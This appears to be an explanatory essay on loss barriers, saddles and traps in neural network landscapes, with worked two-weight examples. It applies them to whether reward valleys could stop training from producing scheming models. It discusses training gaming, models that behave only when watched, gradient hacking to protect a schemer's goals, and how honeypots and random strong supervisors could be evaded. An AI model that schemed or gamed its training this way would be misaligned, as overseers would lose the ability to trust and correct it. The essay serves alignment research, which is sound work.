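# Loss barriers along one path and genuine traps in full parameter space

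## How does a dip along one path differ from a trap?

A barrier is a rise in a neural network's loss (a measure of its error) somewhere along a route between two settings of its weights. A barrier on one route does not show that training cannot get from one setting to the other, since another route may avoid it. A trap is a setting from which every route to a lower loss first passes through a higher one. A barrier is easily mistaken for a trap, and the difference matters in arguments about which kinds of AI system training can produce.

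### Weights, loss and reward

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Write θ for the full list of them. If there are a million weights, θ is one point in a space of a million dimensions, the parameter space, and every point of that space is one complete network. (A million is modest. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, took their opening picture from an image classifier of about that size.)

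The loss L(θ) sums up how badly the network at θ does on its training data. Usually it is an average, over the training examples, of some penalty such as the squared difference between the network's answer and the right one. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the other way, again and again:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

η is the step size, or learning rate. The rule uses only the slope at the current point and no information about the loss further away. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, so each step is noisy. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining trained networks, counts both the random order of the data and augmentation (random alterations of the training examples) as SGD noise.

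Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of right answers. The model tries something, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) gives it a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If we define the loss as minus the average reward, everything about loss barriers also applies to reward, with the sign flipped. A reward valley is a stretch of a path where reward is lower than at the start.

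Reward valleys interest people who worry about advanced AI because of a behaviour called training gaming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) says a model games its training when it understands the training process and deliberately aims to score well by it. He compares this to engineers who work for good performance reviews when their job is to make good widgets. Some might value the reviews for themselves, while others want the raise that follows. A schemer is like the second group, because it games its training so that it, or other AIs, will have more power later. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a schemer by its conduct, as a model that follows its developers' intentions whenever it thinks it is in training or under test, and follows its own goals the rest of the time. That definition includes models with no particular interest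 in power, and the paper's own schemer wants to help as many users as possible. "Scheming" here therefore has Carlsmith's narrower sense.

A high score does not distinguish these models from honest ones. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model working for the grader's approval will act like one working for what its developers want, as long as the grader approves of what the developers want. They also found that successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, increasingly sided with the grader on some tasks. In the experiments of Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, the monitor is on in every training episode, so the policies "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earn the same reward.

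So the honest model and the skilled gamer may earn the same reward, and any obstacle to moving from one to the other has to lie between them. Carlsmith raises the worry in a footnote that SGD could turn a non-schemer into a schemer through small changes to the weights, each of which improves reward. One reason to doubt this is that gaming too unskilled to succeed earns less than honest work. That is a claim about a dip in reward along one path, and we need some definitions to see how far it is from a claim about a trap.

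### Barriers, saddles and traps

Take two points A and B in parameter space and any continuous path from A to B. The path barrier is the highest loss on that path minus the loss at A. It belongs to that path alone. The path people check first is usually the straight line, which consists of the points (1−t)A + tB as t runs from 0 to 1. (Crisostomi's "loss barrier", a common convention, takes the highest loss on the straight line and subtracts the average of the two end losses. His definition assumes ends of about equal loss, and then the two conventions agree. Where the ends differ, measuring from the start is more useful, because the worry is how much worse things must get before they get better.)

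The lowest barrier between A and B is the smallest path barrier over all continuous paths:

lowest barrier = min over paths (max of L along the path) − L(A)

If the smallest barrier over all paths from A to B is zero, some path between them never rises above its starting loss. A detour is a path that avoids a barrier found on another path between the same endpoints.

This "minimum of maxima" has different names in different fields. Li, Tao and Wang (2023), in *Landscape Classification Through Coupling Method*, call the min–max part the "communication height" between A and B. Draxler and colleagues, who borrow their method from molecular physics, call the path that attains it the minimum energy path. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, define the version that matters most for traps. They fix the start at a local minimum, let the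 path end at any lower one, and call the resulting height the "obligatory penalty" for moving to any point of lower loss. A trap is a region where this penalty is positive, and the penalty is the trap's depth.

Several kinds of point look like traps up close because the gradient is zero at all of them. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A critical point is any point with zero gradient. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, and a strict local minimum if every other nearby point has higher loss. A critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

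A strict local minimum is always a trap if the loss is lower somewhere else, because higher loss surrounds it on all sides. A local minimum that is not strict need not be a trap. Sun and colleagues give the example of a single artificial neuron with two weights, v and w, and the loss (1 − v·φ(w))², where φ(w) = −(w−1)²/8. At v = 1, w = 1 the loss is 1, and no nearby point has a lower loss. But the loss is also 1 everywhere on the line w = 1, and once v is negative, a small step to either side of the line lowers it. This path to lower loss never rises above 1, so the lowest barrier is zero and the starting point is not a trap. Gradient descent started there still won't move, because the gradient is zero along the whole line.

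That flat line is an extreme case of a plateau, a region where the gradient is so small that training barely moves even though nothing blocks the way. Training can get stuck without a trap because getting stuck depends on the training method as well as the landscape, while a trap is a feature of the landscape alone.

### A landscape with two weights

All of this fits into one small example. Suppose a "network" has just two weights, x and y, and the loss

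L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² + ε(1 − x) + c·y²

with ε = 0.02 throughout. Training starts at (−1, 0), and the good solution is at (1, 0). The first term makes a circular valley: it is zero on the circle of radius 1 and grows on both sides. The ε term tilts the whole surface gently down towards the right. The c term charges for distance from the x-axis, and c is the number to vary. The loss is 0.04 at the start and 0 at the target.

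Along the straight path, y is zero, so c does not affect the loss. The loss reaches 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 near the centre, so the path barrier is about 0.98.

Now go round the circle. The first term vanishes and y² equals 1 − x², which leaves

L = ε(1 − x) + c(1 − x²)

The slope of this loss as x increases is −ε − 2cx. If c is at most ε/2 = 0.01, the slope is never positive between −1 and 1, so the loss falls along the whole path and the path barrier is zero. At c = 0.005, the loss falls from 0.04 at the start to 0.025 at the top of the circle and 0 at the target. If c is larger than ε/2, the loss rises first, peaks at x = −ε/(2c), then falls. Subtracting the starting loss 2ε from the peak loss gives a barrier of (2c − ε)²/(4c). At c = 0.04, the peak is at x = −0.25 and the barrier is 0.0225.

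| c | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier on the circle | Lowest barrier | The start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | saddle point |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.0225 | 0.0221 | trap |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.98 | trap |

If y is fixed at zero, so that x is the only weight, the start is a trap of depth 0.98 for any c. (The tilt moves the bottom of the well slightly to the right, to x ≈ −0.9975. Descent from (−1, 0) reaches it within a few steps, and "the start" in the table means that point.) If y can vary, whether the start is a trap depends on the curvature of the loss in the y direction, which is about 2c − ε there. At c = 0.04 the curvature is positive, so the start is a strict local minimum and still a trap, though a far shallower one. At c = 0.005 it is negative, so the start is a saddle point, and after a small nudge off the axis, descent carries the weights round the circle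 to the target.

Someone who plotted only the straight line would see the same hump in all three rows. The height of that hump is only an upper bound on the lowest barrier, as is the barrier along the circle. At c = 0.04, a path slightly inside the circle has a barrier of 0.0221. No path has a lower one, because the lowest route between the two minima must peak at a saddle point, and the only two saddle points in this landscape are the highest point of that path and its mirror image across the x-axis, at the same height. (The hump in the middle is a local maximum.) Anyone can check this by listing all the critical points when there are two weights, but nobody can do that with a million. Draxler and colleagues say that their search, which starts from a straight line and bends it downhill, may end at a path that is better only than those near it. Finding a low path proves that a detour exists,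 but failing to find one proves little, because a proof that there is a trap has to cover every path.

Adding dimensions cannot raise the lowest barrier between two points, since every path that was available with y frozen is still available with y free. But even a space of a million dimensions may not contain a way round the barrier. At c = 0.04, freeing the second weight reduces the barrier from 0.98 to 0.0221 without removing it. At c = 2, it doesn't reduce the barrier, because going round raises the loss twice as much as going straight across, and no other path does better than the straight line. In some trained networks, the extra dimensions do help. Sun and colleagues reproduce a picture in which three trained image classifiers lie in separate basins of the plane that passes through them, while a curve outside that plane joins two of the three at nearly constant loss. Researchers use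 the term mode connectivity for the finding that a path of low loss, usually a curved one, can often connect networks that started from different random weights.

Gradient descent may not take a detour even when one exists. The slope of the example's loss in the y direction is y·(4(x² + y² − 1) + 2c), which is zero whenever y is zero. Plain gradient descent that starts exactly on the axis therefore stays there and comes to rest at x ≈ −0.9975, whether c is 0.005 or 2. Something similar happens in the simplest network that Sun and colleagues discuss, which has two weights multiplied together and the loss (vw − 1)². All its minima are global, but the origin is a saddle point, and descent with small steps from a nearby start with v = −w converges to it.

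Such starts are very rare, though. With small enough steps, gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not end at a saddle point, provided that every saddle is "strict", meaning that the loss curves downwards in some direction. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves this for smooth functions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to some functions whose steepness has no overall bound, and shows that the starts which do end at a strict saddle have measure zero. In the example at c = 0.005, these starts are the left half of the x-axis, which has no area in the plane. The theorems guarantee a local minimum, but not a good one. At c = 0.04 the trap is itself a local minimum, so descent that ends there is consistent with them.

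### What to ask of a claimed obstacle

To test the claim that training cannot get from one kind of model to another because performance gets worse in between, we need to ask whether there is a path that avoids the drop, whether training will follow it, and how long that will take.

Whether a detour exists depends only on the loss landscape. It is determined by the lowest barrier across all paths, and the barrier measured along one path is only an upper bound on that value.

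Whether training follows the detour also depends on where it starts and how noisy it is. A little noise usually helps by nudging the weights off the axis, but it can also hurt. Where the floor of a path stays low but its walls get steeper, random steps tend to push the weights back towards the wider part. The path then has an entropic barrier, even though the loss along it never rises.

The time descent takes can matter as much as either a barrier or a trap. With c = 0.005, a step size of 0.1 and a nudge of one millionth off the axis, the distance y grows by about 0.1% per step. It needs roughly 11,500 steps to reach 0.1, and the rest of the way round takes about 3,600 more. With c = 0.0099 there is still no barrier, but the first part takes some 450,000 steps, and anyone watching the loss curve would probably say that training had stopped. Descent can take even longer with more weights.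 *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey, cites non-pathological functions on which descent from a random start needs time exponential in the number of dimensions to escape saddle points.

Given enough time, noise can also carry descent out of a real trap. Li and colleagues study descent with steady random noise of size σ that is equal in all directions, unlike the noise of SGD. For a landscape with two wells, they run two coupled copies of the process and prove, under some conditions, that when σ is small the rate at which the copies meet shrinks like exp(−2H/σ²), where H is the lowest barrier measured from the shallower well. The waiting time therefore grows like exp(2H/σ²). For the example at c = 0.04, H is 0.0221, so this factor is about 80 at σ = 0.1 and about 50 million at half that noise. The two mirror-image ways round the circle affect the constant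 in front but not the exponent. Mistakenly using the straight-line barrier of 0.98 as H would give a factor of about 10⁸⁵ at σ = 0.1.

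## Why might a valley of reward keep a model from learning to game its training?

An honest model whose supervisors make mistakes could earn more reward by taking advantage of them. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, expects training to push capable models in this direction. Her example is an imagined model, Alex, whose human reviewers have biases it can exploit. In a footnote, she allows that gradient descent might have "got stuck" at a benevolent strategy, unable to push Alex toward the one that earns more reward. In another, she says she would take seriously, for example, a good argument that benign behaviour comes so naturally to gradient descent that this outweighs the higher reward for gaming.

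In the comments on the post, a reader gave the simplest argument that a reward valley could keep a model from learning to game its training.

### The incompetent manipulator

Gradient descent searches locally, so it reaches a good network along a nearly continuous path. The reader also assumed that any capability, as measured by a benchmark, changes continuously with the weights, which the comment described as approximately true of almost every known task. Manipulating people and gaming the training process are capabilities too. So before training produces a model that does these things well, it should produce what the comment calls an "incompetent manipulator", which does them badly and fools careless supervisors but not careful ones.

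Developers can lower the reward for incompetent manipulation by setting honeypots, which are test situations that look like a chance to misbehave unnoticed, or by bringing in a high-quality supervisor at random. If the incompetent manipulator then earns less reward than a model that doesn't manipulate at all, gradient descent will not move toward it, and so will never reach the competent manipulator on the far side of the valley. The reader thought a continuous path to a straightforwardly helpful model probably does exist, though it might be very hard to find.

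How large would the penalty have to be? Say that a clumsy gamer gains g in each episode that a weak supervisor grades and loses P in each episode that a strong one grades. (An episode is one stretch of activity for which training gives a reward.) If strong supervisors grade a random fraction r of the episodes, gaming changes the average reward by

(1 − r)g − rP

which is negative when P is greater than g(1 − r)/r. With strong supervisors on 5% of the episodes, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. That seems affordable, as long as the model can't tell which kind of supervisor it has. The valley ends where the model becomes good enough to fool the strong supervisors as well.

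So this valley exists only if developers create it, and even by the comment's account, almost nobody was then doing the necessary work. Part of it might happen anyway, because Cotra expects humans to react badly to blatant reward-grabbing and probably give a large negative reward to a model they catch. She doubts, though, that this would be enough to change the model's motives. She also doubts that developers can build fake opportunities for a takeover that a capable model would mistake for real ones. This seems less of a problem here, because the honeypots only need to fool models that are still clumsy, which are presumably easier to fool.

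The comment compares the incompetent manipulator with a random network, which is a stricter test than the argument requires. A model has usually had a good deal of training by the time it can attempt manipulation, and a valley exists if its incompetent attempts earn less reward than it already gets.

### Goals that are slightly too long

Some sceptics of scheming make a similar argument about goals. A model has a reason to scheme only if it cares more about what it can achieve after oversight ends than about what it can achieve before. If its goals extend slightly beyond the present episode, but not nearly as far as the end of oversight, they only distract it from earning reward.

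The valley could be wide. Suppose that a model values each episode at γ times the one before, that it could achieve the same amount in each, and that 1,000 episodes remain before it could escape oversight. The share of the total value that lies beyond the escape is then γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than half only if γ is above about 0.9993. A model that cares about nothing beyond the current episode has γ = 0. At γ = 0.99 the share is only about 0.004%, so the model has no reason to scheme, but it already cares about many things that its reward doesn't measure.

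Caring about distant outcomes can lower a model's reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it some time in the next century. Training would penalise the model for that. Since gradient descent responds only to the effects of very small changes, it should push γ, the weight the model gives to later outcomes, back down long before γ is high enough for scheming to raise reward.

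In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith makes the general point that SGD can't "hop" to the nearest goal that would earn the maximum reward, since every small change on the way has to increase reward. He gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. A tiny tweak to the strengths of his synapses probably couldn't make him care above all about the distant future, partly because his goals may not sit in a separate "slot" whose contents can change while the rest of his mind works as before. If a model's goals are similarly entangled with everything else in the model, SGD has to change more of it before scheming increases reward.

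The depth of this valley depends on what the training episodes contain. Carlsmith notes that a model that wants gold coins over all time may do just as well as one that wants coins only in this episode, provided that it doesn't know about other episodes or rarely has a chance to trade coins now for coins later. In that case there is no valley between the two goals. Developers can create one by offering such trades and penalising the model for taking them, but they have to do it early. Once the model understands that it is in training, it may turn the trades down because it is scheming.

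The objection about hopping therefore counts against the idea that SGD would create long-term goals because they lead to training gaming, but not against the idea that such goals arise for some other reason and only later lead to gaming. Carlsmith considers the second idea the more traditional story and takes it fairly seriously.

The sceptics also argue from partial derivatives. To scheme, a model needs both a long-term goal and situational awareness, which means understanding that it is in training and how training could change it. If either is useless for scheming without the other, a small increase in one alone brings no extra reward from scheming, so the gradient doesn't point towards either.

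A reward that depends on both awareness and long-term goals does not by itself create a valley. Let a be the model's awareness, b how far ahead its goal reaches, and a·b the extra reward from scheming. The slope is b in the a direction and a in the b direction, so both are zero when a = b = 0. This point is a saddle, much like the one at the origin for the loss (vw − 1)², and reward rises as soon as a and b increase together. A valley also requires subtracting a penalty, such as k·b for the distraction that long-term goals cause. The slope in the b direction is then a − k, so looking further ahead lowers reward while awareness is below k and raises it once awareness is above k.

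So the valley can disappear if awareness grows for other reasons. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Xu (2020) thinks that it will, because a model trained to predict text has to predict text about SGD, and so has to learn how SGD works. Sceptics reply that most text on the internet contains nothing about a model's own situation. Both could be right, since a model can know how training works without knowing that it is in training. Later stages of training, in which a model carries out tasks in the world, give it more reason to learn about its own situation.

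### Could scheming pay at every step?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) expects the route to deceptive alignment, his term for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming, to be short. His example is a model that developers train to collect gold coins. Early on it picks up proxies, rough goals that correlate with what the developers reward, such as heading for the right-hand side of the screen because the coin is always there. Meanwhile it learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. By then, its understanding of what the developers want is more accurate than its proxies, and gradient descent can raise reward by making that understanding control its behavior.

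One way is to replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want. Hubinger thinks this takes a long time, because every slightly wrong pointer lowers performance. The other way is to keep the proxies but make them long-term. The model that cared about gold coins in the next episode now cares about them "forever onwards". It can already plan, so it works out that for now it should do what training rewards, and collect its coins later. Hubinger calls this a "short and simple modification" that gives the model the best training performance its understanding allows.

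Carlsmith objects that SGD simply drops the time limit in the example, rather than lengthening the model's time horizon in gradual steps that each improve reward. In English, dropping the limit means deleting a few words, but the necessary change to the weights may not be small, and half of that change may not bring half of the benefit. The example takes γ from near 0 to 1 and describes the reward only at 1.

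Hubinger's method requires more than this. He says that when the path matters, we should look at how many steps it has and how much each step improves performance. For the gold coins, he gives a reason to think the path is short and ends in good performance, but not that performance improves at every step. When a listener asked whether a change of goals could be incremental, he said it could, with a new circuit forming beside the old proxies and slowly taking over as SGD favored it for performing better. But his answer concerned the pointer, which leads to an obedient model.

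A similar takeover could lead to scheming, and Carlsmith describes one. Suppose that one long-term drive among many starts to motivate some training gaming. Once the machinery for this works, SGD could divert more and more of the model's resources to it, because each increase raises reward. The arithmetic supports him. If the new machinery controls a random fraction m of the episodes, the average reward is

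(1 − m)·R(old) + m·R(new)

which rises steadily from m = 0 whenever the new machinery earns more than the old. There is no valley anywhere on this path. The difficulty is that the new machinery has to be good at gaming before SGD has any reason to expand it, so something else has to build it first. That is why Carlsmith, with some hesitation, counts this as a case where the goal arises independently of training gaming.

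Xu argues most directly that training rewards every step toward scheming. On his account, a model that becomes slightly more deceptive will slightly lower its training loss, and a model that learns slightly more about its training should become slightly more deceptive. Honest alternatives improve more slowly as they get better, because once a proxy agrees with the true objective in 99% of cases, correcting it makes a difference only in the remaining 1%.

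Xu then gives a counterexample to his own claim. Suppose that most of the labels in a training set are "cat", and that the model forms the crude theory that answering "cat" earns a reward of 0.9. If it tries to game its training by acting on that theory, it may earn less than if it had pursued its proxy. Xu points out that the example assumes the model doesn't realise how poor its theory is, since a model that did would have a reason to wait. He still grants that a reward valley is possible, but his numerical illustration doesn't show how common one would be. In that illustration, four quantities (including the model's power and its knowledge of its environment) rise on schedules fixed in advance, and the model becomes deceptive at step 125. Reward doesn't affect the schedules, so a valley couldn't have prevented the deception.

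Carlsmith calls the need for incremental improvement a "relatively strong objection" to the idea that SGD creates schemers' goals because they lead to high reward, but he doesn't rule that idea out. He writes that SGD might "find a way" in a space with enough dimensions. He thinks people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can achieve in such spaces, and gives "you can't evolve eyes" as an example of a mistaken one. He also finds it plausible that SGD works as well as it does because high-dimensional spaces routinely contain routes that nobody would have predicted.

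If SGD does get past the valley, the order in which it builds different kinds of model stops mattering. With enough training, it ends up with whichever kind it favours overall, which might or might not be schemers. Hubinger considers this one of two possibilities and leans slightly towards it. He cites grokking as evidence for it, where a network fails to learn the rule behind an arithmetic task for a very long time and then learns exactly the right algorithm. As evidence against it, he cites repeated fine-tunings of the language model BERT on the same data, some of which generalised in completely different ways to new tasks. These results are evidence about how much the course of training can matter in general, but they don't show whether a model can get past a valley that developers have made on purpose.

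The number of dimensions doesn't determine whether there is a downhill exit either, as the two-weight example showed. How often large networks have one depends on their saddle points and traps, for which there is separate theory and evidence.

### The premises

Set out in full, the blocking argument has four premises:

1. Training changes the weights in small steps, and it does not carry a model across a stretch where reward falls.
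2. Skill at gaming changes continuously with the weights.
3. Clumsy gaming earns less reward than the model was earning before.
4. Every route from the honest model to a skilled gamer passes through clumsy gaming.

These premises imply that training that starts from the honest model never produces a skilled gamer. Nobody in the original exchange states the fourth premise. It is easy to miss because continuity seems to guarantee it, and does guarantee something close to it.

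Let q(θ) be the gaming skill of the network at θ, with q = 0 at the honest model A and q = 1 at the skilled gamer B. Since q is continuous, every path from A to B has to cross the set of all networks with q = ½. The loss somewhere on the path is therefore at least as high as the lowest loss in that set, which gives

lowest barrier ≥ (min of L over all networks with q = ½) − L(A)

If even the best half-skilled network earns less reward than A, no path goes around the valley, however many dimensions the parameter space has. This is the strongest version of the blocking argument, and it is valid.

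But it requires a fact about every half-skilled network, and the argument in the comments covers only those that try to manipulate their supervisors and get caught. Other networks may have the same half-formed skill and not use it, and the argument doesn't cover their reward. The two-weight landscape shows how much this can matter. With c = 0.005, every path from start to target must cross the line x = 0. The straight path crosses it near the top of the hump, but the lowest loss on x = 0 is below the loss at the start.

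The argument about goals has the same gap. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 may well lower reward if everything else about the model stays the same. But to block every route, it would have to lower reward no matter what else changed, including what the model has learned about its training and how often the episodes include anything it could trade away.

A schemer might also try to use a reward valley to protect its goals. Xu discusses gradient hacking, in which a model makes its performance depend on the precise value of its current objective. Where a calculation needs the number n, the model could use n × (length of the objective)/10 instead. This makes no difference while the objective is ten characters long, but if training changes the length, calculations throughout the network go wrong. Xu sees the resulting reward valley around the objective as a way for a schemer to remain one. But the valley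 lies on the path where only the objective changes. A path that adjusts the objective and the calculations that depend on it together may avoid the valley, so a schemer couldn't rely on a single valley any more than its developers could.

### Steep slopes and finite steps

Another commenter accepted that capabilities might be continuous in the formal sense but was not reassured, because the slope could suddenly become very steep. They worried most about models with memory, which do much of their learning outside SGD. Suppose that a model's weights determine how quickly it improves while it works, and that it goes through 500 rounds of improvement in one episode. At 1% per round, its skill grows by a factor of about 145. At 2% per round, it grows by a factor of about 20,000. The final skill is a continuous function of the weights, but a small change to the weights makes a very large difference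 to it. Someone replied that they agreed nobody should rely entirely on continuity, but that a large gain in capability from a single gradient step would still be very surprising, even for models of this kind, and asked for empirical evidence.

A steep slope shortens the stretch of the path where gaming is clumsy, but it doesn't change the height of the barrier. If clumsy gaming lowers reward by a certain amount, it does so whether that stretch is long or short. A shorter stretch weakens the blocking argument only because real training moves in steps of finite length.

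Suppose skill rises along a path in the usual S-curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x/w)), where x is the distance along the path and a smaller w means a steeper rise. Going from 10% to 90% of full skill takes a distance of about 4.4w. If each training step covers 0.001 and w is 0.01, the model spends about 44 steps in this clumsy stretch. If w is 0.0001, a single step can cross it.

A step that long would still have to go in the right direction. At the near edge of a valley, reward falls as the model moves towards gaming, so the full gradient pushes it back, and pushes harder where the edge is steeper. Noise from small batches is the obvious candidate for moving the weights forwards instead. In the earlier example, strong supervisors grade 5% of the episodes, so if each batch has 64 episodes, about one batch in 27 will contain none of their grades. In such a batch, clumsy gaming appears to increase reward,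 so the update will favour it if the model has tried any. With 512 episodes per batch, a batch with none of their grades practically never occurs.

Whether such noise could carry the model across depends strongly on the width of the valley. Suppose that at each step noise moves the weights along the path by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation δ. A single step will then clear a valley of width 3δ about once in 740 tries, one of width 5δ about once in 3.5 million, and one of width 10δ about once in 10²³. Several lucky steps in a row could add up to a crossing, but the slope pushes the weights back after each one. δ is also likely to be small, because the noise is spread over all the weights. If it were equal in all directions (which SGD's noise is not), a step of length 1 in a million dimensions would typically move the weights only about 0.001 along any particular path.

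So finite steps are a serious problem for the blocking argument only if the clumsy stretch is a few steps wide. The compounding example shows that it could be that narrow, but nothing in the thread shows that it would be. A steep slope is a bigger problem for developers who hope to notice clumsy gaming before it becomes skilled. If some route has no valley, and skill along it rises from 10% to 90% in 44 steps, a team that tests its model every thousand steps will probably miss the clumsy version.

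## What does a barrier on the straight line between two networks show?

The blocking argument makes a claim about every route between two kinds of model, but most measurements on real networks cover only the straight line. That path is by far the easiest to check, because the experimenter only has to measure the loss at the points (1 − t)A + tB between networks A and B for a series of values of t. The experimenter would miss a hump narrow enough to fit between two of these values.

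This procedure, linear interpolation, averages the weights of two networks, which is very different from averaging their answers. If A answers 3 and B answers 5, there is no reason to expect the network halfway between them to answer 4. It may answer 40, because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights.

If the loss has no hump along the straight line between two networks, the lowest barrier over all paths between them is zero. A hump shows only that the loss is not convex, because on a straight line a convex function never rises above the higher of its two end values. Convexity would rule out traps, but many non-convex landscapes have no traps either, so a hump does not show that a trap exists.

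### From the starting weights to the trained ones

In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe investigated why training works, at a time when many researchers expected local minima to be a serious problem. They trained seven models, including classifiers of handwritten digits and a recurrent network for text, and measured the loss along the straight line from each model's random initial weights to its trained weights. The loss fell smoothly on most of these lines. They concluded that SGD succeeds because the tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

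Two of their exceptions are more useful here than the rule. In one generative model, the line ran through a second minimum with high loss, but a plot of SGD's route showed that SGD had stayed well away from that minimum. In one digit classifier, the line was smooth, but SGD couldn't reach it because a low, steep ridge kept the weights in a narrow canyon off to one side. The loss along the line did not match what SGD encountered in either model.

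Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment on larger image classifiers and also drew lines to the final weights from points partway through training. For two of the networks, the lines had a hump if they started from about step 16 of 62,560 onward. For ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, humps appeared from about step 256 of 112,590. The humps disappeared after around 2,000 steps in one network, 8,000 in another and 50,000 in ResNet-50. All of these networks reached standard accuracy.

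So for thousands of steps, there was a barrier on the straight line between the current weights and weights that training later reached. Training took some other path, and the loss may have risen along that path too. Frankle measured the loss on test images, not on the training data that SGD uses, and his plots don't show whether the loss rose between one step and the next. With large steps, the weights might even jump over a ridge. But whether SGD went around the barrier or over it, the barrier on the line didn't show where training could go.

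Frankle also found that, on the line from the initial weights, the loss of his larger networks hardly fell until close to the end. For one class of models, *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) traces this plateau to the biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. If the initial weights are tiny, the weights at t are roughly t times the trained ones. In a network of ten layers, a signal that passes through all of them at t = ½ has only about a thousandth of its full strength (½ to the tenth power), while a bias in the last layer still has half, so the output barely depends on the input. SGD changes the layers in different proportions, so it needn't pass through any such network or cross a plateau.

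How often does the line have a bump when training goes well? Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, counted. They trained many small classifiers of digits and clothing, kept those that reached a training loss below 0.1, and checked 50 steps along each line for any rise in loss. (Such a rise need not be a path barrier, since the loss may stay below its starting value throughout.) They compared plain SGD with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. The networks below used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network:

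| Training method | Learning rate | Networks below 0.1 loss | Share with a rise on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 to 0.1 | 116 | 0% |
| SGD | 0.3 | 24 | 17% |
| SGD | 1.0 | 24 | 83% |
| SGD | 3.0 | 16 | 100% |
| Adam | 0.001 | 24 | 17% |
| Adam | 0.03 | 24 | 100% |

The table leaves out networks that failed to train, so it can't show whether a bump makes failure more likely. It does show that training can succeed when there is a bump, and that the training method can determine whether there is one.

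Lucas and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain the bumps. As t goes from 0 to 1, the network's output for a given input traces a curve. If the curve ends at the right answer and turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error falls all the way, so a bump requires at least 90 degrees of turning. This is because the error rises only when the output moves in a direction more than 90 degrees from the direction of the target, and the output must then turn at least that far to reach the target. In their experiments, curves bent more when training had moved the weights further, and high learning rates and Adam both tend to move them further.

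The distance the weights move doesn't reliably predict a bump either. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, trained an 18-layer image classifier under many different settings, usually ten times each. At fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001, the loss fell steadily along the line. At 0.01 it didn't, even though the weights had moved less far than at 0.1, and 0.01 also gave the best test accuracy. Using less training data and pretraining on ImageNet both made the line smoother, but using less data lowered accuracy while pretraining raised it.

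In one experiment, Vlaar and Frankle took runs whose line had a barrier, set the weights to the top of the barrier, and trained from there. Although the loss there was higher than at the original random start, the network trained faster than before, reached higher test accuracy, and had no barrier on its new line. The experiment averaged only five runs, all without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), so the result may not hold in general.

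Vlaar and Frankle judge training by accuracy on new images, which doesn't measure how easily SGD lowers the training loss. A network given little data can be easy to train and still do badly on new images. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about the quality of the final network than about obstacles during training. Frankle's humps and the table above are better evidence about those obstacles.

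### The same network in a different order

A line can also join two trained networks, and barriers are common there. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjecture that many of these barriers are unrelated to what the networks have learned. In their experiments, two VGG-16 networks trained separately on handwritten digits each misclassify under 1% of test digits, but the barrier between them is about 0.90. On a task with a hundred classes, it is 0.99. These look like error rates, since guessing is wrong 90% of the time among ten classes and 99% of the time among a hundred. If so, the network halfway between the two trained ones does no better than chance.

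The proposed explanation is that the two networks have their hidden units in different orders. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function, and passes the result on. If two units in the same layer are swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. But the swap changes the order of the weights, so the network is at a different point in parameter space.

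A network with two hidden units is enough to see what goes wrong. Let

f(x) = v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x)

and let the training data be two examples: the right answer is 1 for x = 1 and also 1 for x = −1. Network A has u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. Its first unit responds to positive inputs, its second to negative ones, and its loss is zero. Network B is A with the units swapped, so u₁ = −1, u₂ = 1, and the loss is again zero. On the straight line between them, u₁ = 1 − 2t and u₂ = −(1 − 2t), which gives

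f(x) = |1 − 2t|·|x|  and  L = (1 − |1 − 2t|)²

The loss is 0.25 a quarter of the way along the line and 1 at the midpoint, where u₁ and u₂ are both zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. The barrier between A and B is therefore as high as the loss of a network that has learned nothing, even though A and B compute the same function.

With only two units, some path from A to B has a lower barrier than the straight line, but no path avoids a barrier entirely. Every path must take u₁ through zero. At that point the first unit contributes nothing to the output, and the second can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the average loss is at least ½. A path with a barrier of exactly ½ exists, so this is the lowest possible barrier.

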